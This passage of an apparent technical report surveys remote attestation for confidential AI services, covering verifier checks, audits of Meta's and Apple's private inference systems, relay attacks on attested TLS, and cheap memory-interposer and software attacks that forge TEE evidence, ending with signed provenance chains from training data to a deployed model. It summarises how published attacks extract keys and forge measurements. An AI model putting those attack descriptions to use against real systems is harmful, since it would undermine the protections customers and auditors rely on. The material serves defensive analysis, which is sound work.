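| 1. Certificate chain and revocation | Something other than a genuine chip signed the evidence, or the maker has withdrawn the key | The chain does not end at the stored root key, or a certificate is on the revocation list |
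| 2. Challenge | Somebody is reusing old evidence | The signed user field differs from the value the verifier computes with its own challenge |
| 3. Firmware version | The chip is genuine but runs firmware with known holes | The version in the chip's certificate is below the minimum |
| 4. Launch measurement | The operator started altered software, or left debugging on | The hash differs from the reference value, or the debug setting is wrong |
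| 5. GPU report | The GPU is not genuine, its firmware is outdated, or confidential mode is off | The report is missing, its signature is invalid, or its measurements do not match |
| 6. Model and data measurements | The provider loaded another model or dataset | The hash of the weights or data differs from the published one |
| 7. Output hash | Somebody changed the answer, or it belongs to another question | The customer's own hash of the text differs from the signed one |

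The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's service before launch and found errors in several of these checks. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 findings, eight of them severe. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

Meta's evidence originally contained nothing from the client. This was a severe mistake, because an attacker who broke into one TEE could have saved its evidence and keys and impersonated the service indefinitely. The evidence now includes a challenge, a random number that the client sends at the start of each connection.

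Another flaw was that Meta's client read the firmware version from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in, so compromised old firmware could report a newer version. The client now reads the version from AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. This is a better source because the key is specific to the firmware version and the certificate records that version.

The launch measurement was correct in two other cases but covered too little. The virtual machine read settings from a file after the processor took the measurement, and an insider could have used one of them to load malicious code. The virtual machine also accepted the host's description of the attached hardware, which could have included a fake device with access to protected memory. A verifier would not have noticed either attack, because every value in the evidence would have matched. Meta now restricts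 the settings to safe values and checks the hardware description during startup. Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE should treat anything it reads as hostile unless the measurement covers it.

Services differ in which component checks the GPU. Cohere's proxy does it from the customer's side. In Meta's design, when the virtual machine starts, it checks the GPU and shuts down if anything fails. The phone therefore never receives the GPU's report and relies on the launch measurement instead.

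Deployed services are more likely to leave out the output hash than any other check. Cohere attaches a certificate to every response, but its documentation describes the certificate as proof of the policy, processor, GPU and software, and does not mention the response text. Meta sends the response over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the customer knows where the text came from. This would not convince a court or regulator, because the customer could have written the text and claimed that it arrived over that connection. Only a signature that covers the text, such as PAL\*M's, can prove to them where it came from.

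The cause of a failed check can't be determined from the failure alone. A routine kernel update changes the launch measurement just as a backdoor does, so a customer with an outdated policy will reject a machine that hasn't been tampered with.

### Where reference values come from

For chip firmware, the verifier uses the manufacturer's values. Meta fetches NVIDIA's values in advance. It also writes the GPU firmware versions it uses into its checking code, so an older version fails the check even if NVIDIA still lists it.

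For the service's own software, the verifier can compute the value itself only if the source is open and the build is reproducible, giving the same bytes every time. Ordinary builds often give different bytes because they pick up the date, the order of files on a disk or a newer version of some library, so developers have to keep all such inputs constant. Cohere describes its software as open source and reproducibly built. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but still had trouble making its builds fully reproducible.

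When the software is closed, a match with the publisher's value shows only that the machine runs the program the publisher intended, and that program could still copy every prompt to a disk.

A provider can publish the compiled program without its source. Researchers can then hash and disassemble it, though compiled code takes much longer to read than source, and it is easier to miss something in it. Publication is more useful if the customer's device refuses any software missing from a public log, because the provider then cannot target one customer with a special version without leaving a public entry.

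### Apple's and Meta's services compared

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In its announcement (quoted in Willison, 2024), Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build and list them in a tamper-proof log. Apple devices send data only to machines that can attest to running listed software.

The service first ran on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company has since extended it to Google Cloud. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections there over a summer preview.

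| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Published software | All binaries, for anyone | Binaries, for "eligible researchers" |
| Kept private | Not specified in the announcement | Models and standing instructions |
| Software log | Append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof | A simple list that Cloudflare keeps and signs |
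| Hardware list | A ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in use | A log of the authorised machines |
| Testing by outsiders | Access to live machines in a research mode | Copies that run in conditions close to production |

Apple's promises let outsiders check more than Meta's do. Anyone can examine Apple's binaries, while Meta decides who can examine its own. Meta may also withhold a binary, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a fix for a security hole that other companies have yet to announce. During that time, phones accept software that outsiders cannot inspect.

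The logs also differ. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that its log is not a Merkle-tree ledger, the kind in which outsiders can detect a deleted or altered entry. WhatsApp users therefore depend on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. NCC Group (2025), which separately audited the service, notes that the log also includes hashes of the standing instructions, so outsiders can see when Meta changes the instructions but can't read them.

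Meta's list of revoked software comes out every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. A host could therefore keep a withdrawn version in use for up to a day by continuing to supply an old list.

On Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent companies for any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a bug in the software that reads prompts does not directly expose the keys.

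The practitioner blog Unmitigated Risk argues that attestation infrastructure in general does not work at scale, and that Apple's approach of matching measurements to a public log is better. This approach is easier for Apple because it controls both the devices and the servers' software. A business that rents a confidential machine from one company and a model from another has to collect reference values from several publishers.

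### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Evidence from a genuine machine can pass all seven checks even when the customer is connected to a different machine. In a relay attack, an attacker between the customer and the genuine machine could present that machine's evidence as its own. The customer would accept the evidence and send the prompt to the attacker.

To prevent this, designers tie the evidence to the connection. Most services use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and derive the keys that encrypt their data. The server also signs part of the handshake with a private key to show who it is. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, which many implementations send inside the server's certificate during the handshake.

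Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data, is typical. *TLS and TEEs*, by its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains how the platform ties its evidence to the connection.

The machine fills the signed user field as follows:

REPORTDATA = H(public key ‖ *n*)

The client recomputes this hash from its own challenge *n* and the public key in the certificate. An attacker who relays the evidence but lacks the matching private key cannot complete the handshake, so the protection depends on that key staying inside the TEE.

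*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence by modelling attested TLS in ProVerif, a protocol checker like Tamarin, and assuming that the server's private key could leak. It lists seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake, which use the client's random numbers, the server's public key, an early key from the handshake, or combinations of these. The analysis found relay attacks against all seven.

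In the model, evidence can be bound at three levels of strength: to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, or to the key that encrypts the customer's data. Each level implies the ones before it. According to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), none of the four implementations that the researchers first studied reached even the first level. Timing is part of the reason, because the machine produces its evidence before the key for the customer's data exists (Van Lare, 2026, *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*).

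### What an attacker needs

The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw in Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to the entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (CVE Program, 2026), an attacker must first extract the connection's private key from the TEE and must also be able to intercept the connection. Extracting the key could involve methods such as physical access, side channels or transient-execution attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the entry in March 2026.

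These requirements make the attack much harder than some coverage suggested. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), for example, describes connections being silently redirected to a compromised machine but does not mention that the attacker needs a stolen key. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has little time to use a stolen one.

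The finding still matters because the connection's key is easier to steal than the chip's attestation key. Ordinary software in the virtual machine generates the connection's key and keeps it in memory, which is why Kolga and Albers (2026) single it out in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker may not need to steal the key if the machine generates it badly. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and software that relied on those numbers could produce predictable keys.

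Under the assumptions of *TEE Anchor* (2026), the key can leak only through a physical attack, so the paper proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for each machine and keep attackers away from it. Meta's log of authorised machines similarly stops outsiders from using a server they bought and tampered with at home. Neither measure helps a customer who distrusts the organisation that owns the machines.

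### How the vendors responded

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. The responses came over the following year:

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Acknowledged the flaw in February 2026, had no patch when the CVE appeared in March, and planned a stronger binding |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July |
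| Test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium | The project archived it in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta Private Processing | Still sent its evidence inside the handshake in October |

In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. They had earlier reported that Meta tied its evidence only to the client's random number. Meta's current design also ties the evidence to the server's public key, which prevents anyone without the private key from relaying it. However, this is one of the seven methods that fail if the private key leaks.

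Miladinovic and colleagues accept that their protocol's security depends entirely on the TEE keeping one key secret, but argue that attestation remains useful because an attacker must break the TEE's isolation before the relay becomes possible. That is a fair point about the relay attack, but some faults in the surrounding code were simpler. Sardar and Bu later found that Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence whose user field was empty or missing, so the evidence was not tied to anything. The advisory rates this flaw's severity at 9.1, higher than the relay attack's. Trail of Bits recommends testing with deliberately faulty evidence, which should catch such errors.

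### Attesting after the connection is set up

Sardar and colleagues recommend moving attestation to after the handshake. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. Both then derive a value from the connection's secrets, and the TEE includes that value and the client's challenge in its evidence. An attacker in the middle would have one connection to the client and another to the TEE, with different secrets, so the relayed evidence would contain the wrong value and the client would reject it.

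Trail of Bits also recommends a value derived from the handshake. The method adds a round of messages. The encrypted connection opens before the check, so the client has to hold back its prompt until the check has passed. But the client can ask for new evidence later without reconnecting, which is useful for long sessions.

Two other proposals keep attestation closer to the handshake. Sardar and colleagues designed a change to the message in which the server signs the handshake, which reaches the second of their three levels. Miladinovic and colleagues plan to adopt it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which works with existing TLS software. During the handshake, the server sends a public value *Y* that it made from a secret number for this connection. TLSLatch puts

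*b* = H(server label, group, *Y*)

into the evidence, where "group" identifies the mathematical setting that both sides agreed to use. The client computes *b* from the *Y* that it received, so evidence for another connection does not match.

Sardar and colleagues hold that a binding needs a shared secret, whereas *Y* is public. But an attacker who copies *Y* cannot derive the connection's keys without the secret number behind it, and an attacker who has that number can already read the connection. TLSLatch therefore seems to avoid depending on a separate signing key, though it does depend on the virtual machine's kernel to identify correctly which connection produced *Y*.

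Cohere's service encrypts each request to an attested public key, so a relay receives only encrypted text. This service too relies on a private key staying inside the TEE.

### Releasing the weights only to machines that pass

Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential computing software, proposes attesting each machine before any connection exists. Only machines that pass receive a shared secret, which they use to set up their connections. However, the secret is stored in the same kind of protected memory as a TLS key, so this method also fails if an attacker can read that memory.

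Developers can protect model weights in the same way, by encrypting them and giving the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. Ordinary cluster software also releases keys, but it relies on the cluster's own control system to identify the program requesting them, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. With attestation, the hardware evidence identifies the program, so the cluster's administrator cannot simply take the key.

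The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, applies this to models that run on a customer's infrastructure. The model's developer signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
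2. The processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, produce evidence covering the challenge, the program's measurement and a fresh public key.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and challenge.
4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested program can open it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

Here the developer's broker is the verifier and the customer's machine is the prover. If the check fails, the machine is left with weights it cannot decrypt. The developer can also withdraw access later. But a machine that has already decrypted the weights still has them in memory, so the withdrawal takes effect there only if the attested program deletes them or stops.

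OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also built the software twice independently and got identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of reproducibility a verifier needs.

The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks all pass, which confirms that the protocol's logic works as written, but they use artificial root certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. A developer who wants to know whether a particular server protects the weights has to test that server separately.

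The standard also provides no way to tell whether a valid signature came from a chip or from somebody who had extracted the chip's key. Key extraction is a greater risk here than in a hosted service because the developer wants to protect the weights from the customer, who may have the server in its own building.

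## Judging whether valid evidence could be forged

A verifier's checks all work only if the chip alone can sign with its key. Anyone who copies that key can fill a report with the expected reference values, add the verifier's challenge and sign the report on any computer, and it will pass every check.

On Intel processors, the most valuable key is the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation keys that sign quotes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate". They used it to certify their own attestation keys and signed reports for software that no TEE protected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, which uses TEEs, reports that one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified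 at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier with reference values would have rejected that quote, but the forger could just as easily have copied in the correct measurements.

A forger with a stolen key cannot change which processor the evidence identifies, because Intel's certificate ties the key to an identifier for that processor. If one processor seems to serve more customers than a single server could handle, somebody may have copied its key. Without such a clue, the stolen key works until somebody discovers the theft and Intel revokes the certificate. Revocation also casts doubt on older evidence from the same key.

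### Attacks through the memory modules

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. Researchers published four attacks, three in 2025 and one in September 2026, that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs physical access to fit the interposer and control of the host's software, and the server's owner has both.

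| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | They extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | They gained read and write access to SGX's protected memory and also defeated SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 | They extracted Intel's keys and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation for work outside any TEE |
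| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | They gave a rogue TDX virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one |

Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and soldering irons. WireTap's equipment was about as cheap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that device costs less than 50 euros. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

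TEE.fail got past attestation checks on both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU by breaking only Intel's. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it as coming from their own machine, alongside forged Intel evidence. Only the processor's quote ties a GPU report to its machine, so forging the quote was enough. Their demonstration used dstack, software from Phala, and one of the programs they ran without protection was a front end for a language model.

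The result was narrower on AMD processors. *TEE Anchor* names Intel's SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine. This is still serious for AI services, because many sign their answers with such keys. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, after researchers including Wilke learned about its contents by watching it change. This does not stop an interposer, which reads the memory traffic directly.

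*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forger may not need to extract a key. The researchers built an interposer that makes memory discard chosen updates, so that the processor continues with old data. On TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded launch measurement with the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement with its genuine key. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. Fitting it takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software.

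### Why memory encryption does not prevent this

Server processors encrypt memory with a method that gives the same output whenever the same data is written to the same address. An eavesdropper can therefore see when data repeats, and can gradually match encrypted values to their contents, including pieces of a secret key. The encryption also does not protect against replay, because an old block still decrypts correctly and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

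Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided both problems but covered much less memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel accepted weaker encryption so that SGX could cover a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

A full remedy needs new hardware, because Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. A new engine could keep a counter for every block of memory and mix it into the encryption, so that each write gives a different result. With an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes of counters. An attacker could replay old counters too, so the processor would also need a Merkle tree over them, with the top hash stored inside the chip. Reading one block could then require several more reads, unless the relevant counters were already in the processor's cache. *TEE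 Anchor* cites performance as one reason Intel discontinued the older SGX, and describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic.

One partial measure needs only software. In a comment under Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a reader quotes press coverage in which the researchers suggest storing a changing counter beside each piece of secret data, so that the encrypted result does not repeat. This doubles the space the data takes up and does not stop replay.

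Some Intel processors also have an optional mode that cryptographically checks the integrity of memory. Intel (2025) recommends using it to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the DDRop researchers read another virtual machine's memory only with this mode off. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say that with the mode on, an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The mode is therefore much more useful to a customer who wants to keep data secret than to a verifier who doubts the machine's owner.

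Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD is adding protection against physical tampering to some chips. The protection is apparently for its Versal line of programmable chips, not the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. Even on EPYC processors, it would not stop an interposer on the memory modules, because it protects the back of the silicon.

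### The chip makers' position and the reply to it

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the protection they promise. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it does not plan to register the 2025 attacks on SGX as vulnerabilities. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after that attack extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD likewise announces no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

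Schneier, a security researcher, replies that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. The chip makers disclosed the limit, so they can fairly deny hiding it. But customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers.

The gap matters even more for claims about AI models, because the party making the claim often owns the machine. A developer that says it trained only on licensed data can fit an interposer to its own server with nobody watching. The equipment costs less than many employees earn in a week, and a false claim to a regulator could be worth millions. The verifier should therefore ask who has had access to the machine and whether any of them would gain from a false result.

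### Forgeries that need only software

Physical security does not stop an attacker who controls the host's software remotely. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed how an AMD processor routes data between its parts, so that its security processor started up without setting the protections correctly. They could then read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (September 2026) achieved the same by diverting the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, which could endanger any signing key that software uses inside those machines.

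Chip makers treat software attacks as vulnerabilities. AMD, for example, assigned CVE-2026-40671 to the flaw behind *SKYFALL*. When a fix comes out, verifiers can raise the minimum firmware version they accept.

That may not work for AMD's EPYC Milan processors, released in 2021. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret can presumably compute the keys for all firmware versions, including fully patched ones. A verifier who does not trust the host's operator should probably stop accepting evidence from Milan machines.

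These results don't make Intel the safer choice overall. The software forgeries are on AMD processors, but TEE.fail and DDRop forged evidence on Intel's.

### Proving who holds the machine

Because a chip cannot measure where it is, a "proof of location" is in practice a signed statement by some organisation that it controls a particular processor. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation reads the processor's unique identifier from data signed by the chip maker and issues a certificate for it. The verifier first checks the attestation evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. If an attacker steals a key from a server at home, evidence signed with that key contains that server's identifier, so the comparison fails. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke a certificate as soon as it sells the machine, without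 waiting for the chip maker.

Other methods differ mainly in who can use them. AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that marks reports as theirs. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner of Intel machines sign for them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the evidence to a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. *TEE Anchor*, a competing proposal, objects that this adds the TPM's weaknesses and takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has people check each processor to verify that the provider controls it, which is slow but doesn't require the provider's signature.

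All these methods depend on the honesty of whoever vouches for the machine. A laboratory can truthfully certify that a server is in its own building and then tamper with the server.

### A customer of a large cloud

Suppose a start-up rents a server from a large cloud company and sells answers from an open model. The start-up has a motive to run a cheaper model, but it has no access to the hardware. The cloud company does, but it has little reason to care which model runs. Hardware evidence therefore deserves considerable trust in this case.

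The Ritual developer's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An interposer attack there would probably need several people, any of whom might reveal it.

The customer still needs to know that the machine is in such a building. According to the post, evidence from Microsoft and Amazon includes the company's signature. Google's evidence for TDX and SEV-SNP did not when the post appeared, although work on adding one was under way. Google publishes its firmware, so somebody could run it on a server in a basement and produce evidence that looked the same as Google's. Amazon's Nitro system does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

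Relying on a TEE to keep data secret requires more caution than relying on it to identify the model. A government can compel a cloud company to cooperate. In 2023, the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Customers who need to keep data from a government should not rely on a TEE within its jurisdiction. The software attacks on AMD processors also threaten secrecy, since a single administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, might be able to carry one out.

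If the cloud company also sells the model, the motives are no longer divided between two companies. The customer is then in much the same position as an auditor at a laboratory.

### An auditor visiting a laboratory

A laboratory that owns its servers has the access, skill and time for any of these attacks, and possibly a strong motive. Its evidence can still catch honest mistakes and interference by outsiders, but by itself it says little about whether the laboratory is lying. An auditor can make it more useful by controlling the hardware before the work starts:

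1. Pick servers at random, or bring them from an independent supplier, and look for extra boards around the memory modules.
2. On Intel machines, perform a factory reset of SGX, which creates a new platform identifier. A key stolen earlier then no longer matches the identifier that the auditor accepts.
3. Record the new identifiers and refuse evidence from any other machine.
4. Close the servers with numbered seals and keep cameras on them. A broken seal does not prove forgery, but the auditor should reject evidence produced after the last time the seal was intact.
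5. Repeat a random sample of the work on machines that the laboratory has never handled.

DDRop needs only a few minutes at the server, so even a short gap in the camera recording could leave enough time for it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that somebody could plant an interposer while a server is in transit, so new machines also need the inspection in step 1. These precautions don't protect evidence about work that finished before the auditor arrived. If the laboratory trained a model on its own servers last year, a valid signature from that time is only slightly better evidence than the laboratory's word.

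Step 5 is the only step that does not depend on the laboratory's hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on it either, but they take far more computation. Both methods check whether the result is correct, but they cannot show that the laboratory kept a user's prompts secret, because a machine can compute the right answer and still leak the prompt.

### Anonymous operators on an open network

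Some networks let anyone contribute a server if it can produce valid attestation evidence. The operator is unknown, owns the machine and can work on it at home. That operator can forge the evidence for about $1,000, so verifiers should give a valid signature almost no weight there.

WireTap's researchers tested this on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to hide its users' data. According to the Ritual developer's post, they joined its test network with forged evidence and received the secret its servers share. They recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary newcomers as trusted machines. Every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

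A customer who only needs correct answers can send the same request to several operators and compare the results. If the model's settings and arithmetic are fixed, one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. But each extra operator that sees the prompt is another place where it can leak. Splitting the data so that no operator sees all of it avoids this, but slows the work and adds network traffic. Customers should keep confidential prompts and unreleased weights off these networks unless someone they trust vouches for each machine.

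### The trust that remains in the chip maker

Seals and guards protect a finished chip, but they don't show how its maker handled the keys. The Ritual developer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets for every processor they sell, but describes the argument for this as speculative. If so, a government could order either company to hand over the secrets, or an employee could steal them. The chip maker also signs the firmware that takes the measurements, so it could sign a version that reports false measurements.

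Evidence from a second chip maker reduces this risk only if it supports the whole claim on its own. For example, a customer could have the same model answer on an Intel machine in one cloud and an AMD machine in another, and compare the results. Rounding differences may cause some mismatches even when nothing has been forged.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that would require less trust in their makers. Its plans include open designs, ways to inspect a finished chip without destroying it, and signing keys derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so the chip does not have to store them. Developing the signing hardware alone is a four-year programme.

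## Building a provenance chain from data to deployed model

Even genuine attestation evidence covers only one operation on one machine. A deployed model is the product of many operations, which several companies may have carried out. To trace the model back to its raw data, a verifier needs a record of every step and a way to check that the records fit together.

### A record for each step

Suppose a software company buys customer-service chats from a data supplier. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on them, quantizes the result, and sells answers from a rented server. The supplier signs a statement about where the chats came from, and each later step adds a record.

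In the table, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the hashes of the raw and processed chats, and *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the hashes of the base, fine-tuned and quantized weights. *t* is the hash of the test questions, and *c* is the hash of the sample text that guides the quantization.

| Record | Input hashes | Tools and settings | Operator | Hardware evidence | Output | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
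| R₀ Origin | None | None | Data supplier | None | *d*₀ | None |
| R₁ Preprocessing | *d*₀ | Cleaning script, tokenizer, library versions | Software company | Processor quote | *d*₁ | H(R₀) |
| R₂ Fine-tuning | *w*₀, *d*₁ | Training program, learning rate, number of passes, random seed | Software company | Processor quote and GPU report | *w*₁ | H(R₁) |
| R₃ Evaluation | *w*₁, *t* | Test program, prompt format | Outside evaluator | Processor quote and GPU report | Hash of the score | H(R₂) |
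| R₄ Quantization | *w*₁, *c* | Conversion program, version, method | Software company | Processor quote | *w*₂ | H(R₂), H(R₃) |
| R₅ Deployment | *w*₂, hash of the standing instructions | Serving software | Software company | Processor quote and GPU report | Hash of the key that signs answers | H(R₄) |

The hardware quote in a record has to be tied to the record's other fields, or someone could copy a genuine quote into a false record. To prevent this, the software in the TEE can hash all the other fields, including the hashes of earlier records, and put the hash in REPORTDATA before it requests the quote. The operator then signs the fields and the quote together to produce the finished record.

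A customer reads the chain backwards. The signature on an answer leads to the key in R₅, and R₅ also contains *w*₂. The customer then finds the record whose output is *w*₂, checks that its hash matches the one in R₅, and repeats these steps back to R₀. The branch for the base model is shorter, and if Meta publishes no training records for *w*₀, the customer can't trace the data behind most of the model's knowledge.

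Suppose the company later wants to hide that its cleaning script left phone numbers in the chats, so it edits R₁. The hash of R₁ then no longer matches the hash stored in R₂. If the company changed R₂ to match, it would break the link to R₃, which the outside evaluator signed. It would also need new hardware evidence for every record it rewrote.

### How Atlas builds the chain

Developers already log many of these details with experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, but usually without signatures, so an outsider has no way to check the entries. Intel Labs built a prototype that collects and signs the records automatically. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe its five parts:

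1. **Measurement client.** A program runs alongside each pipeline, which is the series of operations that make up a step. It hashes every file that goes in or comes out.
2. **Signed transformation records.** The pipeline runs in a TEE. The client notes changes to the data, the settings and the weights, and signs the finished record with a key generated in the TEE.
3. **Chained records.** For each input that passed verification, the client puts the hash of that input's own record into the new one.
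4. **Append-only log.** The client submits the records to a log, which also holds the reference values.
5. **Staged verification.** When a pipeline takes in a file, a verification service first checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with the reference value. It then checks the hardware evidence for the step that produced the file. Finally, it follows the chain as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

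Atlas checks each file as it enters a pipeline, so it can stop an altered dataset before anyone spends money training on it. A customer who checks only the finished model would find the problem after the training was done.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines, and uses Intel TDX. The design assumes that the verification service is honest and that the company running the pipeline may not be. The prototype takes a shortcut that weakens this protection by making the service part of the client, which runs on that company's machine. An outsider would have to run a separate copy of the service.

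Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a language model, and the other used Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B versions of the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time in every test, mostly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call the performance tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones. They don't give the running times behind the percentages or say whether the baseline already ran in a TEE, so the 8% can't be compared directly with PAL\*M's overheads.

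Atlas also lacks GPU attestation. If the company fine-tuned its model on a GPU under Atlas, R₂ would identify the software that sent work to the GPU, but not show whether the GPU was genuine or in confidential mode. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, includes a GPU report in its evidence for fine-tuning and evaluation, and could supply the missing field. Neither system yet covers training spread over many machines.

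According to Spoczynski and colleagues, the log makes it possible to detect inputs that a producer fails to declare, but this is true only of steps that run under Atlas. A producer could mix poisoned records into a dataset on a laptop and then submit the result as raw data, and the provenance chain would begin with the poisoned version.

### What the log adds

A company that owns its servers might forge hardware evidence and could then rewrite most of its provenance chain. A transparency log makes this much harder because it already holds the original records, and outsiders can detect any later change.

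The log is a Merkle tree. Its operator signs the top hash, which stands for every entry below it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, the standard for logs of this kind from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, includes an example with eight entries. To prove that the eighth entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes:

- the hash of the seventh entry
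- the combined hash of the fifth and sixth
- the combined hash of the first four

The verifier hashes its own copy of the eighth entry, joins the result to the first of the three hashes in the proof, and hashes again. It repeats this with the other two and compares the final value with the signed top hash. If its copy differed from the original entry, the two values would not match.

Proving that a record is in a log with *N* entries takes about log₂ *N* hashes, so doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For about a million records (2^20), the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, which matches the figure in the documentation of Quipu-Log, an audit-log program. The verifier doesn't have to download the other records or trust the person who sent the proof.

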